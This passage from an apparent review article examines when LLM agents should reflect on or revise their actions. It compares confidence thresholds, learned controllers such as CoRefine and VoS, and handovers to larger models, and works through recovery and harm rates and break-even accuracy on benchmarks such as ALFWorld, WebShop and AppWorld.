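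In one task, the agent had to find the year a professor's course first appeared on a university's teaching platform. It was about to click on the staff pages because the question mentioned a professor. After reflecting, it chose the section on teaching instead. After reflecting again, it went from "Undergraduate Education" to "Course Introduction", where it found the answer.

Cui and colleagues compared different ways of starting reflection on WebVLN, a set of website tasks with 4,603 test cases:

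| When the agent reflects | Tasks completed | Average steps | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 38.58% | 4.41 | not reported |
| At random | 39.02% | 4.72 | 8.5 |
| At every step | 39.37% | 7.33 | 13.2 |
| More often at low confidence | 39.83% | 4.58 | 8.2 |

This tests the trigger more directly than any experiment in Zhang and colleagues' paper, because it includes random reflection as a comparison. Reflecting when confidence was low had a success rate 0.8 percentage points higher than reflecting at random, and took about the same time. It also did slightly better than reflecting at every step, which took 61% longer. But all the differences are small, and each success rate has a standard error of roughly 0.7 points from the number of test cases alone. Averaging three training runs and using the same cases for every method make the comparisons somewhat more precise.

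Changing κ had similarly small effects:

| κ | Chance of reflecting at a confidence of 0.5 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 39.17% |
| 2 | 37% | 39.52% |
| 4 | 14% | 39.83% |
| 6 | 5% | 38.92% |

Training with reflection also made the model's probabilities better at distinguishing successful attempts from failed ones. Without it, the average probability of the chosen action was 0.71 in successful attempts and 0.65 in failed ones. With it, the averages were 0.74 and 0.57. A prompted agent like that of Zhang and colleagues has no such training, so whether it reflects depends on the confidence the model already states.

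### Learning to stop, rethink or try another approach

A threshold allows only a yes-or-no decision. *Confidence-Guided Self-Refinement* (Jin, Tanno and colleagues, 2026) describes CoRefine, a method in which a trained controller chooses among three actions after a model has worked through a mathematics problem: accept the answer, re-examine the reasoning or try a different approach. If the controller chooses to re-examine, the model sees the end of its previous reasoning and looks for errors. If it chooses a different approach, the prompt explicitly asks for one.

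The controller is a neural network with about 211,000 parameters, and the language model stays unchanged. The program measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are at each token, then averages these values within each of 16 consecutive stretches of the reasoning. The controller's only input is these 16 averages. Its training examples came from past attempts. The researchers labeled correct answers "accept" and labeled wrong answers according to which kind of revision later succeeded. When there was no later attempt, they inferred the label from how confidence changed during the reasoning.

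These changes in confidence were more useful than its overall level. Wrong solutions began with slightly higher confidence than correct ones and ended with lower confidence. In one of the two models that Jin and colleagues examined, confidence rose over the course of correct solutions, while in the other it fell in both correct and wrong solutions. A fixed threshold on a single number would miss these patterns. The researchers also tried to detect uncertainty from words such as "maybe" and "perhaps", but these words were common in correct solutions too.

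CoRefine used an average of 2.7 attempts per problem. With DeepSeek-8B on problems from the 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, it answered 81.3% correctly, compared with 58.0% for a single attempt and 72.6% for a majority vote over 20 attempts. But on a second competition, BRUMO 2025, the majority vote did better, with 91.3% to CoRefine's 86.7%.

To test the decision to stop, Jin and colleagues used a version that explores several solutions at once. In 94 of 120 problems, the controller voted to accept at least half of the solutions, and the final answer was right in 87 of these, or 92.6%. Their other figures imply that at most 15 of the remaining 26 answers were right, so answers were right more often when the controller accepted at least half of the solutions. But the controller's training data came from 30% of the problems in the same competitions, and the 120 problems appear to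 include them, so the controller may be less reliable on new problems.

Deciding when to stop is also easier for a finished solution than for an agent's next action. The controller can use thousands of tokens of reasoning, and another attempt at a mathematics problem has no side effects.

### Cheap checks before each action

A program can catch some mistakes without measuring confidence at all. Meneses dos Santos and Oliveira (2026), in *Cognitive Extensions for Dual-Process Language Agents*, tested this in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of elementary science tasks. Their agent uses a small model to propose actions and a larger one to plan when the small one gets stuck. They added two safeguards:

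- **A check before every action:** the program compares the action with the environment's list of valid actions. It repairs small mismatches and discards the action if it is still invalid. This requires no model call.
- **A critic after stagnation:** if the agent keeps repeating itself or moving around without progress, the larger model writes up to five corrective actions. The program allows at most three such calls per task.

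Together, the safeguards raised the success rate from 24.0% to 41.3% and the average score from 51.7 to 64.3. On average, the check discarded about 20 actions per task and the critic ran only 1.35 times. Calls to the larger model fell from 24.6 to 15.7 per task, so the better results did not come from more deliberation. Meneses dos Santos and Oliveira conclude that most of the gain came from the check.

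That conclusion is plausible, but they did not test the check without the critic. When they allowed six critic calls instead of three, the average score fell to 53.0, almost as low as without either safeguard, even though the check was still in place. Either the additional calls did serious harm or scores vary considerably between runs. The gain was also uneven, with no change in the success rate on tasks of medium length.

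In the kitchen example, this kind of check would stop "take mug 1" at the countertop, even if the agent were certain the mug was there, because an action involving a missing mug would not be on the list. However, it would not stop a valid action that is wrong for the task, such as returning to a desk the agent has already searched or buying the wrong shirt. A developer could therefore run this check first, since it takes little compute, and apply the confidence threshold only to valid actions.

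*Behavioral Controllability of Agentic Models for Information Extraction* (2026) found a similarly small benefit from adding reflection by a language model to an agent that already used rule-based reflection. The agent, which extracts information from documents, produced 165 records with rule-based reflection alone and 168 with both.

### Models that start reflecting by themselves

Reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, often start reflecting without an external trigger, interrupting themselves with phrases such as "Wait" or "Let me check". *ReflCtrl* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied what precedes these interruptions and whether they help. In one model with 8 billion parameters, reflection took up 23% of the reasoning tokens on grade-school mathematics problems and 36% on a harder set, MATH-500.

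Average entropy, which measures uncertainty by the spread of the model's next-token probabilities, was 0.73 in passages just before reflection and 0.60 in other passages. The difference is real but modest. If both sets of values follow normal distributions, a random passage from before reflection has higher entropy than a random other passage only about 61% of the time. Uncertainty therefore seems to be one influence on when these models reflect, but not a precise trigger.

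To find out whether the reflection was useful, Yan and colleagues reduced it directly. They calculated the average difference between the model's internal activations at the start of reflective and other passages, then subtracted a multiple of this difference at the start of each new passage. The table shows the results at the strongest setting:

| Model and problems | Change in tokens | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
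|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, grade-school | −32.4% | 96.50% | 96.36% |
| QwQ-32B, MATH-500 | −20.9% | 93.06% | 92.72% |
| 14-billion-parameter model, grade-school | −43.2% | 95.15% | 95.07% |
| 14-billion-parameter model, MATH-500 | −32.2% | 91.44% | 89.22% |
| 8-billion-parameter model, grade-school | −48.5% | 90.09% | 88.34% |
| 8-billion-parameter model, MATH-500 | −31.6% | 85.98% | 82.14% |

The largest model lost almost no accuracy, while the smaller ones lost two to four points on the harder problems. Encouraging more reflection had little benefit. On the grade-school problems, it more than doubled the number of tokens the 8-billion-parameter model used and raised its accuracy by only 0.16 points.

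An agent built on a reasoning model may already have reconsidered its action before stating how confident it is. If its confidence falls below the threshold, it reviews the same evidence again, which may add less than the first review.

Yan and colleagues also grouped the MATH-500 problems by how often the 8-billion-parameter model normally solved them. Reducing reflection lowered accuracy from 98.0% to 94.8% on the easy problems, from 60.0% to 53.2% on the medium ones, and only from 12.5% to 12.3% on the hardest.

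## Whether low confidence marks the steps where revision helps

With a confidence threshold, an agent revises an action when its confidence is low. This assumes that low confidence predicts that the task will fail, that the current action is wrong, and that revising it will improve the result, but often only some of these are true.

An agent can take a correct action in a task that is bound to fail. If it has deleted the only copy of a file it was supposed to email, telling the user so is the right action, but the task still fails. An agent can also take a wrong action in a task that succeeds, such as opening an empty cupboard before finding the mug in the next one.

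An agent can't always fix an action it is unsure about. If a user never gave a shirt size and can't be reached, for example, the agent can only replace one guess with another.

Intervening can also help most at a step that contains no mistake. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) studied failed runs that an intervention could rescue. The first error, as judged in hindsight, was in the last third of the run, but intervening helped most in the middle. Intervening at a step judged correct also helped more than intervening at one judged wrong.

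### When revision raises accuracy

Two rates determine whether revision helps overall. The recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that revision makes right, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. Suppose a model answers N questions with an initial accuracy of A. It gets (1 − A) × N questions wrong, and revision rescues some of them. It gets A × N right, and revision spoils some of those. Subtracting the losses from the gains and dividing by N gives:

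change in accuracy = (1 − A) × recovery rate − A × harm rate

The change is zero at the break-even point:

A = recovery rate / (recovery rate + harm rate)

Revision raises accuracy if the model's initial accuracy is below this point and lowers it if it is above, because a more accurate model has fewer errors to fix and more correct answers that revision could make wrong.

Tianzhu Zhang reports the counts needed for this calculation for Llama-3.1-8B on the 1,319 grade-school problems of GSM8K. The model first answered 230 correctly, so A is 17.4%. Revision corrected 381 of the 1,089 wrong answers, a recovery rate of 35.0%, and made 44 of the 230 right answers wrong, a harm rate of 19.1%. Accuracy rose by (381 − 44)/1,319, or 25.5 percentage points. Revision breaks even at an initial accuracy of 0.350/(0.350 + 0.191), or 65%. With the same two rates, a model with an initial accuracy of 80%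 would have lost 8 percentage points.

The same calculation for three other models shows how much the starting point matters:

| Model and questions | Initial accuracy | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Break-even point | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 65% | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 92% | +6.5 |
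| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 94% | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 87% | −1.1 |

Llama-3.1-70B corrected the same share of its wrong answers as Llama-3.1-8B and changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones. It still lost accuracy because its initial accuracy was above its break-even point, the level at which revision corrects as many answers as it makes wrong.

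A trigger changes this balance because A becomes the accuracy among only the cases selected for revision. Suppose Llama-3.1-70B is right on only 60% of its low-confidence answers. If its two rates stayed the same, revising just those answers would raise their accuracy by 11 points. But low confidence may mark questions that the model can't answer on a second attempt. If the recovery rate in this group were 5% instead of 35%, revision would lower their accuracy by about 1 point.

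### Choosing which answers to revise

Tianzhu Zhang compared initial and revised answers from 29 open-weight models on BoolQ, GSM8K and Corr2Cause, a set of questions about whether statistical correlations support a causal claim. Revising every answer lowered accuracy for 20 of the 28 models compared on BoolQ, 10 of the 28 on GSM8K and 9 of the 26 on Corr2Cause.

Some of the changes probably have little to do with better or worse judgement. Devstral-2, a 123-billion-parameter model, fell from 91.4% to 30.5% on BoolQ, far below random guessing on yes-or-no questions. Invalid answers counted as wrong, so formatting problems may explain part of the drop. Some of the gains may also be inflated. Qwen2.5-72B initially solved only 40.9% of the GSM8K problems, whereas GPT-4 solved 95.5% of them in 2023, so Qwen's first attempts may have included little step-by-step working.

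Zhang also trained gates, which are small classifiers that decide whether to revise an answer before any revision takes place. They use features of the initial answer, such as its token probabilities, length and format. A fair test compares a gate with both keeping every answer and revising every answer:

| Model and questions | Keep every answer | Revise every answer | Use the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
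| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 21.7% | 20.9% | 20.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 77.8% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, nearly all of the improvement came from revision itself, not from choosing what to revise. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, the gate eliminated a gain of almost 28 points.

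Across the 78 combinations with a gate result, the gate was more accurate than always revising in 41, less accurate in 20 and equal in 17. It beat both simple policies in 19 of 25 combinations on BoolQ, but only 5 of 28 on GSM8K and 5 of 25 on Corr2Cause. Revision usually hurts accuracy on BoolQ, so a gate can do well there by blocking most revisions.

Zhang describes the gate results as exploratory. The surviving records don't show which version of the training code produced each result, or whether the test questions were always separate from those used to choose the gate's threshold. Three records are also inconsistent because they give different accuracies for revising every answer and for a gate that revised every answer, which must be equal. Gains of a fraction of a point have no uncertainty estimates.

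All of these tests used single questions without new evidence. In an agent's task, a bad revision can also disrupt the steps that follow.

### Accurate warnings that lowered success

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) applied the same break-even rule to agents. They trained a small model, the critic, to predict from each step whether the run would fail. On held-out tasks, its predictions had an AUROC of 0.94. When the critic predicted failure, the program either undid the last action and let the agent try again, or let the action stand and added a warning to the agent's input.

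On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, no version of the intervention did better than leaving the agent alone. The best version made no difference to GLM-4.7's score and lowered Qwen-3-8B's by 2.3 percentage points. MiniMax-M2.1 fell from 64.0% to 38.5%, even though the critic predicted its failures with an AUROC of 0.90. MiniMax-M2.1 recovered after 12% of interventions, and its harm rate was about seven times its recovery rate.

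The agents rarely succeeded in ALFWorld, so intervention had fewer successes to disrupt. In a pilot with 50 tasks, Qwen-3-8B had a success rate of 10.7%, a recovery rate of about 12% and a harm rate of about 56%. The harm rate is a rough estimate because only about one task in ten succeeded without intervention. With these rates, intervention was expected to help if the success rate was below 18%, as it was in the pilot. On 202 tasks, adding warnings raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%.

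Before adding any trigger for revision, a developer could run a small pilot on the same tasks with and without revision. The developer would then count how many tasks change from failure to success and how many change from success to failure.

### Equal risk, different chances of rescue

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Calibration Is Not Control*. They replayed ALFWorld runs up to a chosen step, then tried three options from that same point: letting the agent continue, handing the task to an expert, or quitting. They scored each option by its outcome minus its costs, and quitting scored zero.

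When a model estimated the risk of failure at above 0.7, handing the task to an expert was the best option in 46% of cases and quitting was best in 48%. The expert could rescue the task in the first group but not in the second. Both groups were spread across the same range of risk scores, so no threshold on those scores can separate them.

Better calibration doesn't help, because it changes the confidence scores without changing their order. Zhang, Wan and colleagues reduced the calibration error of a confidence score from 0.463 to 0.006. After they chose new thresholds, the average loss from wrong decisions was still 0.318.

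The average loss fell from 0.513 to 0.094 when the model was trained to predict the result of handing over instead of the risk of failure. The 26 input features, the type of model and the decision rule stayed the same, so the inputs contained useful information that the failure score did not capture.

A later test of the approach used 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 in place of the expert. A controller trained on the outcomes of each option handed over 35% of tasks and completed 45%. A controller based on the risk of failure handed over 48% and completed 37%.

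These gains depended on having someone more capable take over. When the same model checked its own answer instead, training on outcomes reduced the average loss by only 0.029 on GSM8K and 0.019 on HotpotQA, and the HotpotQA reduction could be due to chance. In a small pilot with eight situations from ALFWorld, prompting the same model to correct its course completed up to three tasks, but did better than simply continuing in at most one situation. Reflection is much closer to these cases than to a handover, because the same model revises its own work.

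### When uncertainty predicts harm

The relationship between uncertainty and the value of revision can even reverse. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning*, gave agents extra computation at some steps. In most environments, the program tried up to five candidate actions in copies of the environment and took the one with the best score. They then measured how the entropy of the model's token probabilities related to the benefit of this extra search. A positive correlation means that it helped more when the model was less certain:

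| Task | Qwen3-4B | Phi-3.5-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | −0.33 | +0.18 | −0.35 |
| FEVER (checking claims against Wikipedia) | −0.12 | −0.16 | +0.43 |
| WebShop | +0.13 | +0.34 | +0.29 |
| APPS (programming problems) | +0.32 | −0.02 | −0.25 |

Only on WebShop did the relationship between uncertainty and the benefit of extra computation have the same sign for all three models. On the other tasks, a rule that adds computation when uncertainty is high would help one model and harm another.

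Li, Huang and colleagues explain the reversals by distinguishing two kinds of uncertain situation. Sometimes an agent has several workable options, and comparing them helps it find the best. At other times it lacks evidence or has misread what it has, and further attempts rely on the same missing or misread evidence. Entropy alone is not enough to identify which situation the agent is in. How often each occurs depends on the task and on what the model already knows.

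Their method, DIAL, learns from experience which steps benefit. It has three stages:

1. Over 50 practice tasks, the program decides at random whether to try the extra search at each step. When it does, it compares the resulting action with the agent's original choice from the same state.
2. It describes each step by features such as the step number, token entropy and number of available actions. A language model proposes further features for the task.
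3. It fits a simple classifier that predicts whether the search will help, discarding features that add nothing.

The random choice in the first stage matters because data collected only at uncertain steps could not show whether confident steps would have benefited more from revision.

DIAL had or tied for the highest success rate in 16 of 18 combinations of task and model. Li, Huang and colleagues also tested the stated-confidence trigger of Zhang and colleagues, but replaced reflection with the extra search that DIAL uses. On HotpotQA with Qwen3-4B, this version had a success rate of 95.0%, compared with 95.2% for DIAL. With Phi-3.5-mini, its success rate was 31.2%, compared with 92.3% for DIAL, using about the same amount of compute.

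An agent that learns the wrong direction can do worse than one that does no extra search. When Li, Huang and colleagues reversed the learned weights for FEVER, success fell from 49.8% to 13.0%, below the 37.0% the agent reached without extra search.

The search in these experiments used the environment's own scoring to choose among actions, an advantage that reflection lacks. A shopping agent outside a simulator can't see how a purchase will score before making it. Even with this advantage, extra search lowered success on one task, a crafting game, from 29.8% to 22.8%.

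### Passing uncertain steps to a larger model

*ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) uses low confidence to decide which model should act. A smaller model proposes each action. If its uncertainty is above a threshold, a larger model reasons about the step from scratch and chooses the action instead. The uncertainty score is usually perplexity, which is high when the model gave low probabilities to the tokens it wrote.

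To check whether such scores identify wrong steps, the researchers had GPT-5.2 judge 2,411 steps from 100 ALFWorld runs, and it marked 856 as wrong. Uncertainty in the action text separated wrong steps from right ones with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71, compared with 0.60 to 0.68 for uncertainty in the reasoning before it. The steps marked wrong included going in circles and revisiting the same room, so the scores may partly be detecting agents that are already stuck.

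Piatrashyn and colleagues set the threshold to allow about five calls to the larger model per task, and compared it with making the calls at random steps. These are the results for 400 ALFWorld tasks with Qwen3-80B as the smaller model and GPT-5.2 as the larger:

| Method | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Smaller model only | 68.3% |
| Larger model at random steps | 77.0% |
| Larger model at uncertain steps | 80.8% |
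| Larger model only | 78.3% |

Having a better model act occasionally, at random steps, produced about 70% of the total gain. Choosing uncertain steps instead added another 3.8 points, or about 15 tasks, which is only slightly more than one standard error.

Calls triggered by uncertainty came mostly late in the ALFWorld runs. Piatrashyn and colleagues explain that the smaller model becomes less certain as it goes further down a bad path. A stronger model may still be able to complete the task at that point, but an agent that reflects has only its own abilities.

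### Intervening at every step

Li, Duan and colleagues measured the value of intervening at every step except the last, not only at those where a trigger fires. They ran two agents, based on Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B, on AppWorld, ALFWorld and WebShop, which produced 1,864 trajectories. They then replayed each trajectory up to every step in turn, inserted a message and let the agent continue to the end. With four kinds of intervention, this took about 82,000 reruns:

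- **Reflection:** the agent's own model compares its situation with the goal, and the agent must do the same before every later action.
- **Critic feedback:** a critic checks the work in a copy of the environment and suggests a corrected action if it finds a problem.
- **A stronger model:** another model chooses the next action.
- **Guidance from past failures:** the agent's model reads a list of common failure patterns, diagnoses the current problem and suggests what to do next.

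The study recorded how much each rerun changed the final score. A successful run already has full marks, so intervening in it can only lower the score or leave it unchanged.

On AppWorld, uncertainty moderately predicted which runs would fail. A classifier that combined 14 uncertainty scores had an AUROC of up to 0.73 for Gemma and 0.71 for Qwen. But intervening at a random step of a successful run reduced task completion by up to 14 percentage points for Gemma and 32 for Qwen, depending on the intervention. Qwen completed 65.5% of tasks without intervention, so by the break-even formula, an intervention with a harm rate of 32% would have to rescue 61% of Qwen's failed runs to leave the success rate unchanged.

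Uncertainty was a much poorer guide to where an intervention would help. Within each failed run, the researchers ranked the steps by uncertainty and by the measured benefit of guidance from past failures, then correlated the two rankings (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship). The best uncertainty score had a median correlation of only 0.15 for both agents. For every score, the correlation was negative in at least a quarter of the runs.

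That best score was P(True), the probability the model gives to the answer "True" when asked whether its step is correct. It was one of the weakest predictors of failure for Gemma, and for Qwen its AUROC was 0.44, worse than chance. Even so, for both agents and all four interventions, the step it ranked as most uncertain was more often the best place to intervene than a random step was. A developer who chose a confidence score by how well it predicts failure could therefore discard the one most useful for timing interventions.

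The best step for intervening also depended on the intervention. Different interventions tended to rescue some of the same runs, with correlations of 0.17 to 0.66, but their rankings of steps within a run were only weakly correlated, with averages of 0.02 to 0.19. A step where reflection helps is therefore often not one where a stronger model would help.

### Learning the value of an intervention

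Li, Duan and colleagues used the reruns to train a monitor called VoS, short for "value of steering". It estimates how much an intervention at step t would change the final score, given the uncertainty scores:

V(t) = expected (score with an intervention at t − score without it)

The inputs are the 14 uncertainty scores, how they compare with other steps in the same run, and the step number. The monitor intervenes if V(t) reaches a threshold θ. During a run, it can act at the first step that reaches the threshold. If the program can reset the environment, the monitor can also examine the whole run afterwards and rewind to the step with the highest V(t).

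A harm budget determines θ by limiting the share of successful runs the monitor may disturb. The program takes the highest estimated value in each successful training run and sets θ so that at most the permitted share of runs reach θ. With 100 successful runs and a budget of 10%, for example, at most ten may reach θ. The program tries budgets of 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% and keeps the one with the best training score. The budget is calibrated on past runs, so new runs can exceed it.

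VoS used guidance from past failures and intervened at most once per run. Li, Duan and colleagues compared it with five earlier methods that use uncertainty, including versions of ReDAct, DIAL and the trigger of Zhang and colleagues. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, or the average score for WebShop. In each pair, the first figure is for rewinding after the run and the second for intervening during it:

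| Task and agent | No intervention | Low-confidence trigger of Zhang and colleagues | ReDAct | VoS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, Gemma | 69.0 | 68.1 / 69.2 | 69.3 / 69.4 | 73.4 / 73.6 |
| AppWorld, Qwen | 65.5 | 65.1 / 65.1 | 66.0 / 64.3 | 66.5 / 66.6 |
| ALFWorld, Gemma | 74.5 | 74.7 / 74.9 | 76.1 / 76.1 | 85.2 / 82.6 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen | 52.5 | 62.4 / 68.2 | 64.9 / 69.4 | 78.4 / 71.1 |
| WebShop, Gemma | 66.7 | 67.1 / 67.7 | 68.3 / 68.6 | 72.3 / 72.6 |
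| WebShop, Qwen | 62.5 | 61.2 / 61.4 | 63.2 / 64.2 | 67.1 / 65.6 |

VoS scored higher than no intervention in all 12 settings, by 7.8 points on average, and had the best score in 11. DIAL scored best in the other setting, with 66.0 on WebShop with Qwen during the run. It also came close to VoS on ALFWorld with Gemma during the run, scoring 82.0, but gained at most one point on AppWorld. DIAL's classifier used only the step number and token entropy here, and guidance from past failures replaced its extra search, which would have needed access to AppWorld's hidden tests.

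The low-confidence trigger did better than no intervention in seven settings and worse in five. Its average gain was 2.0 points, but all of that came from ALFWorld with Qwen. Over the other ten settings, it lost an average of 0.2 points.

Even the gains in ALFWorld may have little to do with reflection. Rerunning an agent from the same step without any message can also change the outcome. After Li, Duan and colleagues subtracted this effect, the trigger's advantage in ALFWorld with Qwen was only 0.3 points, both after and during the run. VoS kept an advantage of 17.3 points after the run and 15.7 points during it.

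### How the comparison differs from the original method

These scores don't measure the full method of Zhang and colleagues, because Li, Duan and colleagues didn't reproduce its memory of past doubts or its resampling with a confidence-weighted vote. They left out the memory because it doubled the agent's output in their runs and seemed to prompt further thinking rather than help decide when to intervene.

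The trigger used self-evaluation, the family of scores that includes P(True), instead of stated confidence. Stated confidence would have been hard to use because Gemma gave a confidence of 1.0 at 86% of its steps. A monitor based on stated confidence alone achieved at most about a third of VoS's gain on AppWorld.

The reflection step also differed from Zhang and colleagues' method. The reflection message was based on ReflAct, an earlier method that has the agent compare its current state with its goal, and it did not quote the agent's explanation of its uncertainty. The message arrived after the program had executed the uncertain action, so the agent could change only what it did next, whereas Zhang and colleagues' method replaces the uncertain action itself.

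The choice of intervention affected the results. When the same trigger started guidance from past failures instead of reflection, the score on AppWorld with Gemma rose from 68.1% to 72.2% for rewinding, but the score on ALFWorld with Qwen fell from 62.4% to 55.3%. The comparison shows that low self-evaluated confidence is an unreliable trigger for one kind of reflection, but it does not establish how well the original combination chooses its steps.

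### What made the learned monitor work

To find out what VoS gained from measured outcomes, Li, Duan and colleagues trained it to predict other things while keeping the rest the same. These are the results on AppWorld with Gemma, where the agent completed 69.0% of tasks without intervention:

| What the monitor learned to predict | After the run | During the run |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the run fails | 69.3% | 72.5% |
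| Whether intervening helps, yes or no | 70.8% | 72.1% |
| Whether the step is correct | 71.6% | 72.6% |
| The chance of success without intervening | 71.4% | 72.1% |
| How much intervening changes the score | 73.4% | 73.6% |

Predicting failure barely helped the monitor choose among all the steps of a finished run. It worked better during a run, where its results differed by only 1.1 points from those of predicting the change in score. Knowing whether a step was correct was not enough either, as expected if the best place to intervene is often not where the error occurred.

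Restricting interventions was equally important. Intervening once in every run lowered Qwen's success on AppWorld by 9.9 points. Raising the harm budget to 100%, which lets the monitor intervene in almost every run, reduced VoS's gains in nine of the 12 settings.

No single family of uncertainty scores was best in every setting either. Self-evaluation was best in nine of the twelve settings. A monitor that used all 14 scores was never more than 1.2 points behind the best.

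Reflection remained a weak intervention even when a trained monitor chose the steps. For Gemma on AppWorld, it added about one point, while guidance from past failures added 4.5. On ALFWorld, reflection added 8.0 points after the run but only 1.8 during it. On WebShop, it added 2.6 points after the run and 0.2 during it. Letting the monitor choose among all four interventions did not reliably improve on guidance alone.

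The main obstacle to training such a monitor is that it takes about 44 reruns for each original trajectory. The reruns also require an environment that the program can reset, and a new agent or task requires new data. Some of the reruns may be unnecessary. In a separate ALFWorld experiment, Zhang, Wan and colleagues collected only a quarter of the additional reruns, choosing those where their predictions were least certain, and kept 92% of the gain.

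## Effects of revised actions on task success

Zhang and colleagues tested their full method, which combines stored doubts, a confidence threshold and resampling, on 140 tasks each from ALFWorld and WebShop. It completed more tasks in both environments than any method they compared it with. Its lead over an ordinary agent is too large to plausibly be chance, but its lead over a simple vote among samples could be.

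### Success rates on household and shopping tasks

Zhang and colleagues compared their method with three existing methods and with an ordinary agent, which reasons and acts without reviewing its actions. The first existing method, Reflexion, let the agent learn from two failed attempts at a task before the scored attempt. The second had the agent double-check its action at every step. The third, self-consistency, sampled six actions at every step and took the most common one. They also tested two partial versions of their own method, one that stored doubts but never reflected and one that reflected without storing its doubts.

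The table gives the share of tasks completed, with the corresponding number of tasks in brackets:

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 63.6% (89) | 29.3% (41) |
| Reflexion | 67.9% (95) | 30.7% (43) |
| Double-checking every step | 66.4% (93) | 33.4% (about 47) |
| Self-consistency | 69.5% (about 97) | 37.1% (52) |
| Stored doubts only | 65.7% (92) | 31.4% (44) |
| Reflection only | 72.9% (102) | 38.6% (54) |
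| Full method | 74.3% (104) | 42.9% (60) |

Two of the counts are approximate because 69.5% and 33.4% do not match any whole number out of 140. The paper's text gives 42.5% for the full method on WebShop, but the 13.6-point gain in the same sentence fits only the table's 42.9%.

Most of the gain came from reflection. Agents completed 13 more tasks in each environment with reflection alone, and three more with stored doubts alone. Combining the two added two tasks in ALFWorld and six in WebShop over reflection alone. These are small numbers, and Matsnev found that storing doubts did not raise average success across five models.

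Self-consistency is the most demanding comparison because it also gives the agent extra samples. The full method led it by 4.8 percentage points in ALFWorld and 5.8 in WebShop. For two success rates p₁ and p₂, each from n tasks, the standard error of the difference is:

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

The standard error of the lead is 5.4 points for ALFWorld and 5.8 for WebShop, so each lead is about one standard error. Combining the two results raises this to only about 1.3 standard errors. The formula treats the runs as independent, although both agents attempted the same tasks. A task-by-task comparison might detect a smaller difference, but Zhang and colleagues published task-by-task results only for the ordinary agent.

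The full method may still use fewer model calls than self-consistency, which takes six samples at every step. In a separate experiment at the default threshold, reflection started at about 35% of steps, which implies between two and five model calls per step. Matching self-consistency's success rate with fewer calls would be useful.

Zhang and colleagues do not say which of their seven models produced the table. They report that, on average across models, the full method beat the ordinary agent by 7.7 points when both had the full history and by 11.0 points when both normally saw only the last five steps. The short-history comparison favours the full method because only that agent can load older steps when reflection gives a weak result. For GPT-5.1, they attribute a gain of 17.9 points to loading the full history. Much of the benefit with a short history may therefore come from seeing more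 observations rather than from reconsidering the same ones.

### Recoveries and losses

For ALFWorld, Zhang and colleagues also report how often the full method and the ordinary agent succeeded on the same tasks. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Full method succeeds | Full method fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary agent succeeds** | 84 | 5 |
| **Ordinary agent fails** | 20 | 31 |

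The full method succeeded on 20 of the 51 tasks that the ordinary agent failed (39%), but failed on 5 of the 89 that the ordinary agent completed (5.6%). The paper's main text gives these rates as 14.3% and 3.6%, which are shares of all 140 tasks. This mistake makes the first rate look much lower than it was.

A split of 20 to 5 is unlikely to be chance. If the method made no difference, each of the 25 tasks with different outcomes would be equally likely to favour either agent. The probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is:

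p = 2 × [C(25,0) + C(25,1) + … + C(25,5)] / 2²⁵ ≈ 0.004

Here C(25,k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks out of 25.

The test shows that the two agents differ, but not that reflection caused all 25 changes. The full method adds a confidence instruction and stored doubts to the prompt, so the two agents can take different actions before any reflection starts. This may have changed some tasks from failure to success and others from success to failure. In the partial retest by Li, Duan and colleagues, most of the apparent gain in ALFWorld disappeared once they subtracted the effect of simply rerunning the agent.

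The recovered tasks averaged 18.1 steps, compared with 13.7 for the tasks both agents solved. Both agents failed 31 tasks in one attempt each. A third attempt might succeed, so these failures do not establish Zhang and colleagues' claim that the tasks mark a hard limit of the underlying model.

With the observed recovery and harm rates, the break-even point is:

0.392 / (0.392 + 0.056) = 87%

The ordinary agent's success rate of 63.6% is well below the break-even point, which leaves room for revision to help. If an agent started at 92% and the rates stayed the same, the method would lower its success by 2 points. The break-even estimate is imprecise because it depends on only five losses. A 95% confidence interval for the harm rate runs from about 2% to 13%, which puts the break-even point between 95% and 75%. A stronger agent's remaining failures may also be harder to recover, which would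 lower the break-even point.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports a similar pattern for single questions. The study collected models' answers to slightly altered questions, then had the models reflect on those answers as if they were responses to the original questions. Reflection helped only where the models' normal accuracy was lowest, and became harmful as that accuracy rose.

Improving the first attempt raises final success by less than the improvement itself. *Confident First, Reflective Second* (2026), which applies the same formula to questions about videos, gives the value of each additional correct first answer as 1 minus the sum of the recovery and harm rates. With the ALFWorld rates, that value is 0.55. If developers improved the ordinary agent so that it solved 10 more tasks, the full method would solve only about 5.5 more, because it would already have recovered about four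 of those 10 and would now spoil about half a task.

### Abandoning a correct action

Zhang and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to over-correction. In ALFWorld, for example, the agent correctly identified a pen and then walked away from it. Sometimes the model also adds a constraint that is not in the task.

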